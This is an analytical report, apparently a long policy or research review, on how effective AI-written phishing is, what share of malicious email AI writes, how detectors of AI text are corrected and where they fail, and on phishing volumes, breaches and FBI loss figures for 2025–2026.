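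The three cents cover only searching and computing. They leave out the work of building the software, the internet domains for the invented senders, the service that delivered the emails, and quality control. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content, which a criminal might not bother to do. These costs matter much more to someone who sends a few hundred emails than to someone who sends a million.

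### The lure can matter more than the author

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), reports how much an email's lure alone can change the result. The lure is the email's pretext, such as an expiring password or a parcel waiting for collection. The paper analyses ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, sent to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The experiment tested security training and did not compare AI with human writers.

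Within one organisation, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. A message about enrolling for staff benefits, a subject similar to vacation policy, drew clicks from only 7.6%.

If a researcher picked two of these ten emails at random and labelled one "AI" and the other "human", one would have at least twice the other's click rate in 29 of the 45 possible pairs. A ratio of 2 between a single AI email and a single human email is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect, however many people receive them.

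The generic side of the Braunschweig experiment has this weakness because it used only two texts. The two lowest click rates at the California hospitals, both below 2%, came from messages about passwords and accounts, the same type of lure as the human generic email at Braunschweig. Braunschweig staff had also seen similar messages in earlier training. Two password lures that the university sent to different groups of staff in 2024 got clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients, compared with 4.1% in the experiment. A stronger generic lure would have reduced the apparent benefit of personalisation. The click rate for AI spear phishing is less affected because it is an average over thousands of different emails.

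Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, did more to hold the lure constant. They tested GPT-4 against a communications professional on 9,129 employees of a large public university in the United States. GPT-4 and the professional received the same instructions for three emails. The researchers then lightly edited the human versions to match the AI versions in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, as they would if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account.

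| Lure | Clicked, human email | Clicked, GPT-4 email | Entered login details, human email | Entered login details, GPT-4 email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Remote job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Having GPT-4 write the emails instead of the professional multiplied the overall click rate by 1.1, while changing the lure from the job offer to the supervisor's request multiplied it by 4.6. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request then entered their login details, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. The supervisor's request therefore collected about ten times as many logins from a similar number of recipients.

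GPT-4 clearly beat the human writer only with the eclipse email, by 3.7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.7. The overall difference is 1.2 points, with an interval from just below zero to 2.5. Bethany and colleagues mark it as statistically significant in a table, but it falls slightly short by the usual two-sided test. The large number of recipients also makes the comparison between GPT-4 and human writers look more precise than it is, because the experiment used only three pairs of texts and one human writer. A different professional might have written a better eclipse email.

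Two other large studies are less informative. Weinz and colleagues (2025) studied 36,699 recipients at organisations of different sizes. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, especially in smaller companies, and AI emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. The smallest company received only about 60 emails of three different kinds, so a 30% click rate for one kind could mean only about six clicks. Nathan Sniegowski's 2025 master's thesis at Marquette University covered 23,743 recipients. Czybik and colleagues cite its finding that emails from specially trained models often seemed more credible, but they don't give its click rates.

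### Warnings and spam filters

A week before the first simulated attack, everyone at Braunschweig received a message saying that a phishing exercise would take place in the following weeks. It linked to training material and told staff to delete suspicious emails without clicking. The university's administration and staff council required this announcement. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who had received no such briefing clicked more often, and conclude that their own click rates are probably lower than a real attacker would achieve.

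That conclusion is reasonable for each click rate but not necessarily for the ratio between two of them. A warning may work better against a familiar password message than against an email about the recipient's own research. If it prevented 60% of clicks on generic emails but only 30% of clicks on tailored ones, a true tailored-to-generic ratio of 1.5 would appear as 2.6, exaggerating the advantage of personalisation.

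BIFOLD lists the warning, the staff's earlier security training and the use of simple models as reasons to think the true effect is larger. The argument about the models is strong, but the one about training is weaker because Ho and colleagues found that employees trained after failing a simulation clicked on later ones only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received no training.

Spam filters have a more obvious effect. The Braunschweig researchers had the university exempt their sending server from its filter, and the emails in the other two experiments also bypassed filtering. At the California hospitals, the exemption accidentally failed for one group of employees in each of two months, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of their simulated phishing emails. Ho and colleagues excluded those groups from the analysis.

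When Czybik and colleagues sent their emails through the Braunschweig filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. The emails were new and mostly unique, and the senders' domains had no history of abuse. Real campaigns often lack these advantages, particularly once recipients begin to report them. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, the security team counted 18,693 phishing attempts that its systems caught in 60 days and 934 that got through, about 5% of the total. If only 5% of the AI spear phishing emails at Braunschweig had reached an inbox, every 1,000 sent would have produced about 5 clicks instead of 100.

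Exempting test emails from filtering raises the click rate per email sent for every kind of phishing, but it may make AI's advantage look smaller than it is. A filter can recognise thousands of copies of one generic message more easily than thousands of different ones, so tailoring could help an attacker both by getting more emails delivered and by persuading more people to click. None of these experiments measured the effect on delivery.

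### Personalisation and the human expert

The workplace experiments suggest that personalisation raises clicks. At Braunschweig it did so whether a human or a model tailored the message. The American results are consistent with this, since the most successful of the three lures exploited the recipient's relationship with a supervisor. Such targeting can be both useful and simple, because an attacker needs only an organisational chart and a standard text.

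The studies disagree about whether AI can match a human expert. Heiding and colleagues recorded a click rate of 54% for both, and GPT-4 did about as well as the communications professional. But at Braunschweig, the human's click rate was 2.3 times the AI's, with an interval from about 1.6 to 3.4. The group the human targeted had only 100 people, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

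The human writers' task differed between experiments. Heiding's experts wrote one text for their whole group while the AI tailored each email, and at the American university neither side researched individuals. Braunschweig was the only experiment in which a human and a model both tailored every email to its recipient. The equal results elsewhere may therefore mean that the AI's research on each person made up for less skilful writing, or that experts have little advantage when they write for a broad audience.

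The Braunschweig models were also weak, with between 3 and 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a single processor. The researchers chose them partly to protect staff data. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT compiled better profiles. Czybik and colleagues therefore treat their AI click rate as a lower bound on what better models could achieve. They treat the human rate of 24.2% as an upper bound, which is harder to justify because it came from one researcher working for seven minutes per email. An expert who spent an afternoon on one target might do much better, and so might a frontier model of late 2026.

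## Estimating how much malicious email is written with AI

The experiments show how people respond to AI-written phishing, but not how much of it criminals send. The AI share is the fraction of malicious messages or campaigns in which attackers used AI. Published estimates of this share for 2024 to 2026 range from below 1% to 86%, and most come from companies that sell email security or training. The best documented estimate comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the company had detected. They estimate that by April 2025 language models wrote at least 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise messages.

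### The Columbia, Chicago and Barracuda study

Wei Hao, Van Tran and colleagues presented the study *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* at the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2025. The emails they analyzed date from February 2022 to April 2025. CybersecAsia reported that the main difficulty was that the researchers could see an email's content but not how it was produced.

The researchers estimated each detector's false-positive rate using malicious emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote nearly all of those emails, so the share that a detector flags as AI-written is its false-positive rate. To find out how many AI-written emails the detectors would miss, the researchers had language models write a varied set of emails and ran the detectors on those too.

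The researchers used three detection methods, and all three showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. They based the published percentages on the most precise method, the one whose flagged emails were most likely to be AI-written. Such a detector raises few false alarms but usually misses more AI text, so they present their estimates as conservative.

The old emails are a good test set because they are real attacks on the same company's customers. Detectors that do well on student essays or news articles may do badly on fake invoices. The method assumes that a false-positive rate from 2022 still holds in 2025, but people who write malicious email by hand may have changed their style since then. The test for missed emails has a similar weakness, because criminals may use different models and instructions than the researchers did.

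The 51% figure is the AI share of spam, which includes a good deal of unwanted advertising, so it does not measure the AI share of phishing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), a summary of the research for customers, describes the dataset as "unsolicited and malicious" email. The business email compromise messages, which typically target a senior person, are closer to the attacks in the experiments. The title's reference to "your inbox" is also too broad, because the data cover only mail that one company detected, mostly for recipients in countries where English is widely spoken.

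The 51% figure is the share of spam written with AI in April 2025 alone, but Barracuda (2026), summarising a *Forbes* article, gave it as the share of all spam detected between February 2022 and April 2025. If the share rose in a straight line from zero at ChatGPT's release to 51%, and the volume of spam stayed constant, the average over those 39 months would be a little under 20%.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

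The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Let *π* be the true AI share, *t* the true-positive rate (the fraction of AI-written emails that the detector flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the fraction of human-written emails that it flags). The flagged share *q* then has two parts:

*q* = *πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*

Solving for *π* gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

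*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of emails, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a true-positive rate of 80%. The share written with AI is then (5 − 3) / (80 − 3), or 2.6%, about half the share flagged. Out of 10,000 emails, AI wrote 260, and the detector flags 208 of them. It also flags 292 of the 9,740 that people wrote, so most of the 500 flagged emails are false positives.

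An estimate this low depends heavily on knowing the false-positive rate exactly. The table holds the true-positive rate at 80% and varies only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True share if the detector flags 5% | True share if the detector flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% | 61.5% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 61.0% |
| 4% | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 60.0% |

An error of one or two percentage points in the false-positive rate hardly changes the estimate when the detector flags half of all emails, but it can double the estimate or reduce it to zero when the detector flags 5%. Errors of this size are hard to avoid. A researcher who tests the detector on 1,000 old emails and sees 30 false alarms can conclude only that the false-positive rate is probably between 2% and 4%. If the detector then flags 5% of new emails, the true AI share could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.8%. If the false-positive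 rate has since risen to 6%, using that rate in the formula gives a negative share.

An error in the true-positive rate scales low and high estimates by the same proportion. If the detector catches 60% of AI-written emails instead of 80%, the estimates in both columns rise by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5% in one and from 61% to 82% in the other.

The formula also shows that the study's result for spam is more robust than its result for business email compromise. Suppose that 51% and 14% are the shares flagged, and that the false-positive rate had risen unnoticed to 5% in 2025. If the detector caught every AI-written email, which is the assumption that gives the lowest estimates, the AI share would be 48% for spam and 9.5% for business email compromise. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the shares would be 46% and 4.4%. Only a very bad detector would overturn the finding that AI writes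 a large part of spam, but the 14% could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### What makes AI-written email hard to detect

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. The security company LevelBlue describes two common measures. One is perplexity, which is low when each word is easy to predict from the words before it, and the other is burstiness, the variation in the structure and length of sentences. AI text tends to score lower on both. For a text of *N* words, if a language model gives the *i*-th word a probability *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is

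exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A text in which every word had a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Short emails are hard to judge because perplexity is based on an average over the words. The random error in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so the average for a 25-word message is about four times as noisy as the average for a 400-word one. This affects business email compromise, which often opens with a line or two asking whether the recipient is at their desk. Barracuda's explanation for the gap between 51% and 14%, that attackers have been slower to use AI where precision counts, is plausible, but part of the gap could come from the detector. If the detector caught only 40% of AI-written business email compromise messages and raised no false alarms, a flagged share of 14% would mean that 35% were actually written with AI.

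It is unclear whether an email written by a person and polished by AI should count as AI-written, and such emails are also hard to detect. If a fraudster writes an email and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, the result is partly human and partly machine-made, but a detector with only two classes must label it as one or the other. Light editing may go undetected, while heavy editing can make the whole email look AI-written even though a person chose the story, the target and the request.

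If an attacker writes an email in Vietnamese and uses a language model to translate it into English, the email counts fully toward the AI share. But translation software could already do this before 2022, so the gain from using AI may be small. Detectors can also wrongly flag emails by people writing in a second language, who tend to use common words in simple, predictable sentences.

Some analysts look for telltale phrases instead. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT upended email* lists "delves into the intricacies of" and "I hope this message finds you well" among the signs of AI writing in malicious emails that its customers submitted. The second phrase was common in business email long before ChatGPT. Lists like this also go out of date, because each new model writes differently and an attacker can ask for a plainer style.

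AI text becomes harder to detect as models improve and write more like humans. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* cites a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that any detector's performance is limited by the total variation distance *V* between human and AI text, which is 0 when the two are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. The chance that a detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text is at most ½ + *V* − *V*²/2. When *V* is 0.2, this limit is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

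The proof is about judging single texts, and estimating a share is easier. A detector that is too unreliable to judge any one email can still be used to estimate the share of AI-written emails in a million, provided that it flags AI text somewhat more often than human text and researchers know both rates. But the closer the two rates are, the more a small error in either one distorts the estimate. For example, if a detector flags 30% of AI-written emails and 20% of human-written ones, and it flags 21% of a sample, then AI wrote 10% of the sample. If the detector actually flags 21% of human-written emails, AI wrote none of the sample.

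Some attacks contain no text to analyse. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) describes a group it calls Tektite Vulture, which sends emails consisting of a single clickable image so that filters have no text to scan. A text detector also can't show whether attackers used AI to research the target or to write the code for a fake login page.

### Polishing, variants and poor personalisation

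Hao and colleagues also found that the emails their detector attributed to AI were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than the rest. They were not significantly more urgent, although scammers commonly use urgency to pressure victims. According to Columbia Engineering, Hao concluded that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies.

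The evidence on formality is weaker than it looks. If a detector responds to smooth, regular prose, the emails it flags will be smoother and more regular than the rest, however attackers use AI. It will be more likely to misclassify clumsy emails written by AI and careful ones written by people. This objection applies less to the result on urgency, because there is no obvious reason for a detector to flag urgent emails more or less often than calm ones.

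The researchers also found spam emails that appear to be reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement and keep the one that gets more responses. The emails show that attackers produce variants, but not that they track which ones get more responses. Attackers might vary the wording only to evade filters.

Neither use resembles the AI spear phishing in the experiments. Other field data suggest that personalised phishing was still rare or crude. In the comparison by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, real spear-phishing emails scored 8.6% for personalisation, while the AI emails scored between 75% and 92%. The researchers note that some of the real emails from 2023 onwards may have been partly written with AI. If so, those attackers were using AI for something other than adding personal detail.

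Baker and Cartier (2026) describe automatic personalisation in *Phishing Trends Report*. Their employer, the security-training company Hoxhunt, collects suspicious emails that its customers' employees report. Attackers often use templates with slots for the target's details, and when the software fails to fill a slot, the recipient sees a placeholder such as "##victimdomain##". Hoxhunt observed no decline in these mistakes during 2025. Such templates don't require AI, since advertisers have filled in names this way for decades.

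### Why companies' estimates range from under 1% to 86%

Hoxhunt's estimates have changed a great deal. Cartier (2026), in *AI Phishing Attacks*, reports an analysis from early 2025 in which between 0.7% and 4.7% of 386,000 malicious emails were "fully crafted" by AI. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) specifies that the range refers to phishing emails from 2024 that had got past email filters. An estimate this low is very sensitive to false positives, as the correction formula suggests, because a false-positive rate of just 1% would exceed the bottom of the range.

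Hoxhunt found signs of AI in 4% of reported phishing emails in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Baker and Cartier call this a 14-fold surge, which is right for December, but the January figure was ten times November's. The November sample was smaller than the other two, though 4% was in line with earlier months.

Hoxhunt's analysts looked for visible features, such as emojis beside the requested action, rounded buttons, boxes with a thick left border and polished grammar. They also looked for tidy labels, such as "Main Content", in the code of the email or the page it linked to. Web designers produce code like this as well as language models. The description of the method doesn't give a false-positive rate, but running the same checks on emails from before November 2022 would provide one.

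A jump from 4% to 56% in a month is too large to come from a small error rate, so something in the emails must have changed. A widely sold phishing kit may have begun to include templates made with AI, which would have led all its users to start sending emails with these features at once. The jump therefore doesn't show that half of all phishers took up AI within weeks. The season may also have contributed, since fake offers and promotions were the most common theme among the suspected AI emails of November and December. Hao and colleagues' data end in April 2025, so they can't show what caused the jump.

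KnowBe4 (2026), which sells security training and email protection, gives the highest figure. It announced in a press release that 86% of phishing attacks are "AI driven". Enterprise Security Tech gives the number as 85.8% over six months and describes it as the share of attacks that used AI "in some capacity", which is a much weaker claim. An attack might count because AI helped to find the target, fix a sentence or vary a subject line. ITPro's *Email Security at an Inflection Point* quotes a similar figure from the software company Kaseya, that 83% of phishing emails contain AI-generated content.

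The security company VIPRE estimated that 40% of business email compromise emails in the second quarter of 2024 were AI-generated, according to Digitalisation World's *40% of Business Email Compromise emails are AI-generated* (2024). This is well above Hao and colleagues' 14%, and the gap is even larger for the same period, since they found a steady rise up to April 2025 and their figure for mid-2024 would have been lower. One likely reason for the gap is that the two define the fraud differently. VIPRE classed 49% of the 226 million spam emails it detected that quarter, or about 111 million, as business email compromise. A category that large must include many emails that other analysts would call ordinary spam, where AI is more common.

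| Source | Emails counted | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt | phishing that passed filters, 2024 | wholly written by AI | 0.7% to 4.7% |
| Hao and colleagues | business email compromise, April 2025 | text that a calibrated detector attributes to AI | about 14% |
| VIPRE, in Digitalisation World | business email compromise, broadly defined, mid-2024 | "AI-generated" | 40% |
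| Hao and colleagues | spam, April 2025 | text that a calibrated detector attributes to AI | at least 51% |
| Baker and Cartier | phishing that employees reported, November 2025 to January 2026 | signs of AI in the email or linked page | 4%, 56%, 40% |
| Kaseya, in ITPro | phishing, 2026 report | any AI-generated content | 83% |
| KnowBe4, in Enterprise Security Tech | phishing, six months to early 2026 | AI used "in some capacity" | 86% |

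Companies can report very different AI shares, even when they all measure correctly, because they sample different emails. Suppose half of 1,000 phishing emails are written by AI, and a filter stops 99% of the AI emails and 90% of the human ones. Five AI emails and 50 human ones reach the inbox. A company that studies all attacks would report an AI share of 50%, and one that studies only delivered emails would report 9%. If the filter were worse at catching AI emails than human ones, the second company would report the higher share.

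Relying on employees' reports also distorts estimates, because the better AI is at deceiving people, the more those reports would understate its use. Suppose that AI wrote 10% of the phishing emails that reach employees, and that employees report 20% of the human-written ones but only 10% of the AI-written ones because those are more convincing. AI's share of the reported emails would then be about 5%.

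The result also depends on whether the analyst counts emails or campaigns. KnowBe4 attributes 29,859 emails in 78 campaigns to a group it calls Laterite Magpie, and 11,312 emails in 254 campaigns to another, Sulphur Kestrel. If only Laterite Magpie used AI, the two groups' combined AI share would be 73% of emails but 23% of campaigns.

All of these companies sell protection against phishing, so they benefit when customers worry about it. Their measurements may still be accurate, and Hoxhunt published its low figures while complaining of hyped marketing elsewhere. But a company can choose its definition and which month to put in the headline. Cartier's article, updated in November 2026, opens with the jump to 56% the previous December, although the share had already fallen to 40% by January. Barracuda ends its summary by recommending email security with AI-based detection. Barracuda's estimate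 deserves more trust than the others, mainly because university researchers helped to produce it, tested the detectors on emails of known origin and published the method at an academic conference.

The low estimates for 2024 and the high ones for 2026 may both be roughly right, since AI use has probably grown. But the definitions also changed, so the difference between Hoxhunt's 4.7% and KnowBe4's 86% does not measure that growth. The most reliable trend comes from Hao and colleagues' data, because they used the same detectors on the same kinds of email throughout.

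### Use of AI and success

None of these estimates shows whether AI-written emails succeed more often. Hao and colleagues analysed what attackers sent and did not record who clicked, replied or paid. Hao said that better writing makes spam harder to detect and "potentially more convincing". *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that co-author Asaf Cidon of Columbia was not concerned about the 51% as long as AI-generated spam remains text. Either could be right, because attackers might adopt AI simply to save time.

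AI phishing can also become more effective without becoming much more common. In March 2025, Hoxhunt announced that simulated phishing by its own AI agents was 24% more effective than its human experts' attempts, whereas in 2023 it had been 31% less effective. Its analysts still found AI in fewer than 5% of reported attacks each month until December 2025.

Comparing success rates would require knowing AI's share of successful attacks as well as its share of all attacks. If AI wrote half of all phishing emails and half of those that led to a stolen password, AI emails would succeed as often as the others. If its share of the successful emails were 80% instead, AI emails would succeed four times as often. That ratio would still not measure uplift, because attackers who adopt AI may be more skilled than the rest or may choose easier targets.

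## Attack volumes, breaches and losses

Records for 2025 and 2026 show no clear rise in phishing attacks or losses, though both should increase if AI has made phishing more profitable. Microsoft's count of phishing emails fell during the first half of 2026, while an industry association's count of phishing websites rose. Reported losses from business email compromise have hardly changed since 2023. Cyberattacks using AI increased sharply in autumn 2026, but the fullest official account of that increase describes automated hacking, not phishing.

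### Microsoft's count of phishing emails

Microsoft (2026) screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day and publishes quarterly counts of the phishing threats it detects. It reported about 8.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a little under 2% of the mail it screened, and 7.6 billion for the second. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise at the end of the third quarter, to nearly 3 billion in September alone. The table gives the counts in billions. Those for February, May, July and August are derived from the other published figures.

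| Quarter of 2026 | Total | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 8.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| April to June | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| July to September | 7.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

September's count was 41% higher than August's but only slightly higher than January's. August had the lowest count of the nine months, so much of the apparent surge comes from using it as the starting point. Microsoft doesn't attribute the rise to AI when it presents the September figure. It also says that QR code phishing, which had driven much of the activity early in the year, remained far below its peak.

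The count depends on Microsoft's filters as well as on how much phishing criminals send. A better filter raises the count even if nobody sends more phishing, and emails that the filter misses aren't counted. Detection doesn't always mean an attack failed. In the third quarter, Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious messages that forged the addresses of business services such as DocuSign, and many of them still reached inboxes because customers had set up exceptions that overrode the filter.

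Each email also counts equally, however much damage it could do. Microsoft detected 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter, about one for every 800 phishing threats. If such attacks doubled, the total would rise by only about 0.1%. Their monthly number more than doubled in April, to nearly 9 million, then fell by 62% in May. Microsoft attributes the spike to a few very large campaigns.

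Attackers can run large campaigns without AI. On 1 June, one attacker reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, posing as executives to obtain customer records or redirect salaries. Microsoft traced the messages to a script that filled in names and addresses and sent the finished emails through a commercial bulk-email service. Microsoft says nobody could practically reach this scale by hand.

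### Other counts for the same months

In its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) counts phishing sites rather than emails as "attacks". Each unique site found through reports from members and the public is one attack, even if thousands of different links lead to it. The APWG also counts email campaigns, which it distinguishes by subject line. The security company Fortra contributes figures on business email compromise to the report.

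| What is counted | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing threats in email (Microsoft) | 8.3 billion | 7.6 billion | −8% |
| Phishing sites (APWG) | 971,181 | 1,069,681 | +10% |
| Business email compromise attacks (Microsoft) | 10.7 million | about 16 million | about +50% |
| Business email compromise seeking a wire transfer (Fortra, in APWG) | not given | not given | +88% |
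| Phishing email campaigns (APWG) | 35,583 | 83,951 | +136% |

All of these changes could be accurate. If criminals send 8% fewer emails but link to 10% more websites, Microsoft's count falls while the APWG's rises. In June, Microsoft's count was its lowest of the first half of the year, while the APWG's was its highest since April 2023. Fortra attributes much of the increase in wire-transfer fraud to one gang, which it calls Scripted Sparrow.

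Attack counts also depend on what users can report. The APWG warns that some email systems treat phishing messages forwarded to it as threats and block them. A change in one large provider's settings could therefore alter the number of campaigns reported even if criminals sent the same messages.

The APWG's counts of phishing sites are poor evidence that AI either increased or reduced phishing. The count rose during 2026, but over a longer period it fell 29% as AI improved, from 597,789 in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 425,808 in June 2026. The APWG's report doesn't mention AI as a cause of either change.

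### What the Tycoon2FA takedown changed

Tycoon2FA, which appeared in August 2023, rented out ready-made phishing tools and servers. Its fake login pages could intercept logins in real time, which defeated many forms of multifactor authentication. In early March 2026, Microsoft worked with Europol and industry companies to disrupt the service. The operation is a useful test of before-and-after comparisons because its date is known and Microsoft can trace individual emails to Tycoon2FA.

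Microsoft reports that phishing linked to Tycoon2FA fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026, which it describes as a 92% decline since the operation against Tycoon2FA began. But the volume had already dropped to 8.9 million in February, before the operation, so about 45% of the decline came earlier. From February to June, the decline was 87%. Microsoft suggests that the earlier drop may have come from a lull after the holidays and from its disruption of RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon2FA customers used to send their emails. By July, the volume had fallen to about 21,000 messages.

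The takedown also affected the number of phishing attacks that use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. Criminals put one in front of a fake login page to keep security scanners out. These attacks fell by 81%, from 11.9 million in March to 2.2 million in June, while Tycoon2FA's share of the sites fell from 41% to 12%. If its share of the emails was similar, Tycoon2FA accounted for about 4.6 million of the decline, or a little under half.

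CAPTCHA phishing through other services fell by about 72% over the same months. The takedown may have discouraged some of the criminals using those services, but March's volume had also been more than twice February's, so some decline was likely anyway. An analyst who didn't know about the takedown could easily have attributed the whole 81% decline to new AI-based filters.

The Tycoon2FA takedown had almost no effect on Microsoft's overall count of phishing threats. Even at 15.1 million messages a month, Tycoon2FA would have made up only about 0.6% of that count. From February to June, its monthly volume fell by nearly 8 million while the overall count fell by roughly 400 million, so about 98% of the overall decline had other causes.

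AI is harder to study this way than Tycoon2FA. Criminals adopted AI gradually, so researchers can't compare attacks before and after a single date, and AI-written emails don't link to a known set of servers.

### How break-ins begin

Breach records cover attacks that succeeded, so they are closer to actual harm than counts of emails are. In its 2025 report, Microsoft traced 28% of the breaches investigated by its incident team to phishing or other social engineering, 18% to unpatched web systems and 12% to exposed remote-access services. The 2026 edition still describes people as a heavily exploited way in. Microsoft (2026) adds that AI is changing the speed, scale and personalisation of these attacks, but that observation doesn't show how many more of them succeed.

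The telecommunications company Verizon combines data from many organisations in its annual breach report. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Software flaws were the most common starting point, accounting for 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). They overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Stolen credentials accounted for 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Phishing must therefore have started fewer than 31% of the breaches. The same article reports that people contributed to 62% of breaches, but this category is much broader than phishing and includes employees' mistakes.

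Phishing's share of breaches can fall even when phishing causes more of them. Suppose 280 of 1,000 breaches begin with phishing in one year. The next year, phishing causes 20% more breaches and everything else causes 60% more. Phishing then accounts for 336 of 1,488 breaches, so its share drops from 28% to 23%. The categories also overlap. If one criminal steals a password by phishing and sells it to another who uses it weeks later, an investigator may see only the stolen password.

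In its announcement, Verizon links the rise of software flaws to AI, which it says has shortened attacks from months to hours. The ranking doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. Verizon also acknowledges that the data predate the latest frontier models, so the report can't show how much those models have helped attackers.

### Reported losses

In 2025, the FBI received more than a million complaints about internet crime, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Losses were 26% higher than in 2024. Investment fraud was the largest category, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise contributed little to the long-term growth in losses, because its losses have risen more slowly than consumer prices since 2023.

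Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints to the FBI, 191,561, but that count is a poor measure of the harm phishing causes. The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime, so losses that began with a phishing email may be recorded under business email compromise, investment fraud or data breach, depending on what the criminal did next.

The 2025 report was the first to count complaints involving AI separately. SecureWorld, a publisher of security news, gives the number as 22,364, about 2% of the total. These complaints account for $893 million in losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the amounts for two kinds of fraud.

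| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | more than $30 million | about 1% |

These figures depend heavily on what victims notice. Someone who discovers that a relative never made a desperate phone call may suspect a cloned voice, but the victim of a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The FBI acknowledges that its figures for AI could be too low.

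Hao and colleagues estimate that AI wrote about 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025, which suggests how much AI use victims might miss. If those messages caused 14% of the losses, they cost about $430 million, and victims would have linked only about 7% of that amount to AI. This assumes that AI-written messages were as successful and as costly as the others, which nobody has established.

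The total may also include scams in which the criminals never used AI, because many investment scams promise profits from AI trading software and victims might mention AI for that reason. A large part of the losses comes from relatively few people. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI complaints and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 each.

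SecureWorld describes the $893 million as a floor. It may well be a floor for losses in which criminals used AI, but it isn't one for misuse uplift. If AI helps a criminal steal $100,000 from someone who would otherwise have lost $80,000, the uplift is $20,000, but the FBI records the full $100,000. The $893 million could therefore be much larger than the uplift among those victims, even if all of them were correct that criminals had used AI.

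The FBI didn't track AI in 2024, so nobody can tell whether these losses rose in 2025. The figures for 2026 will allow a comparison, but an increase could partly reflect wider awareness of AI scams.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because AI could find old software flaws on a much larger scale. Officials had not yet observed a matching increase in attacks on those flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

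Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency based this on incidents in several sectors in which attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, developed for security testing, let AI agents carry out many steps of a break-in. The NCSC said the agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers no new capability.

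*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes hacking in which attackers looked for weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems. Such attacks don't require an employee to click on anything. The rise therefore can't confirm the large effects found in phishing experiments, but it does suggest that AI can increase the volume of attacks without giving attackers new methods.

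In a summary of its 2026 report, which covers the year to June, Microsoft (2026) says the volume of attacks orchestrated by AI is still low and people direct most complex break-ins. In the AI-run intrusions that Microsoft had seen, attackers consistently got in by hacking exposed services with known flaws.

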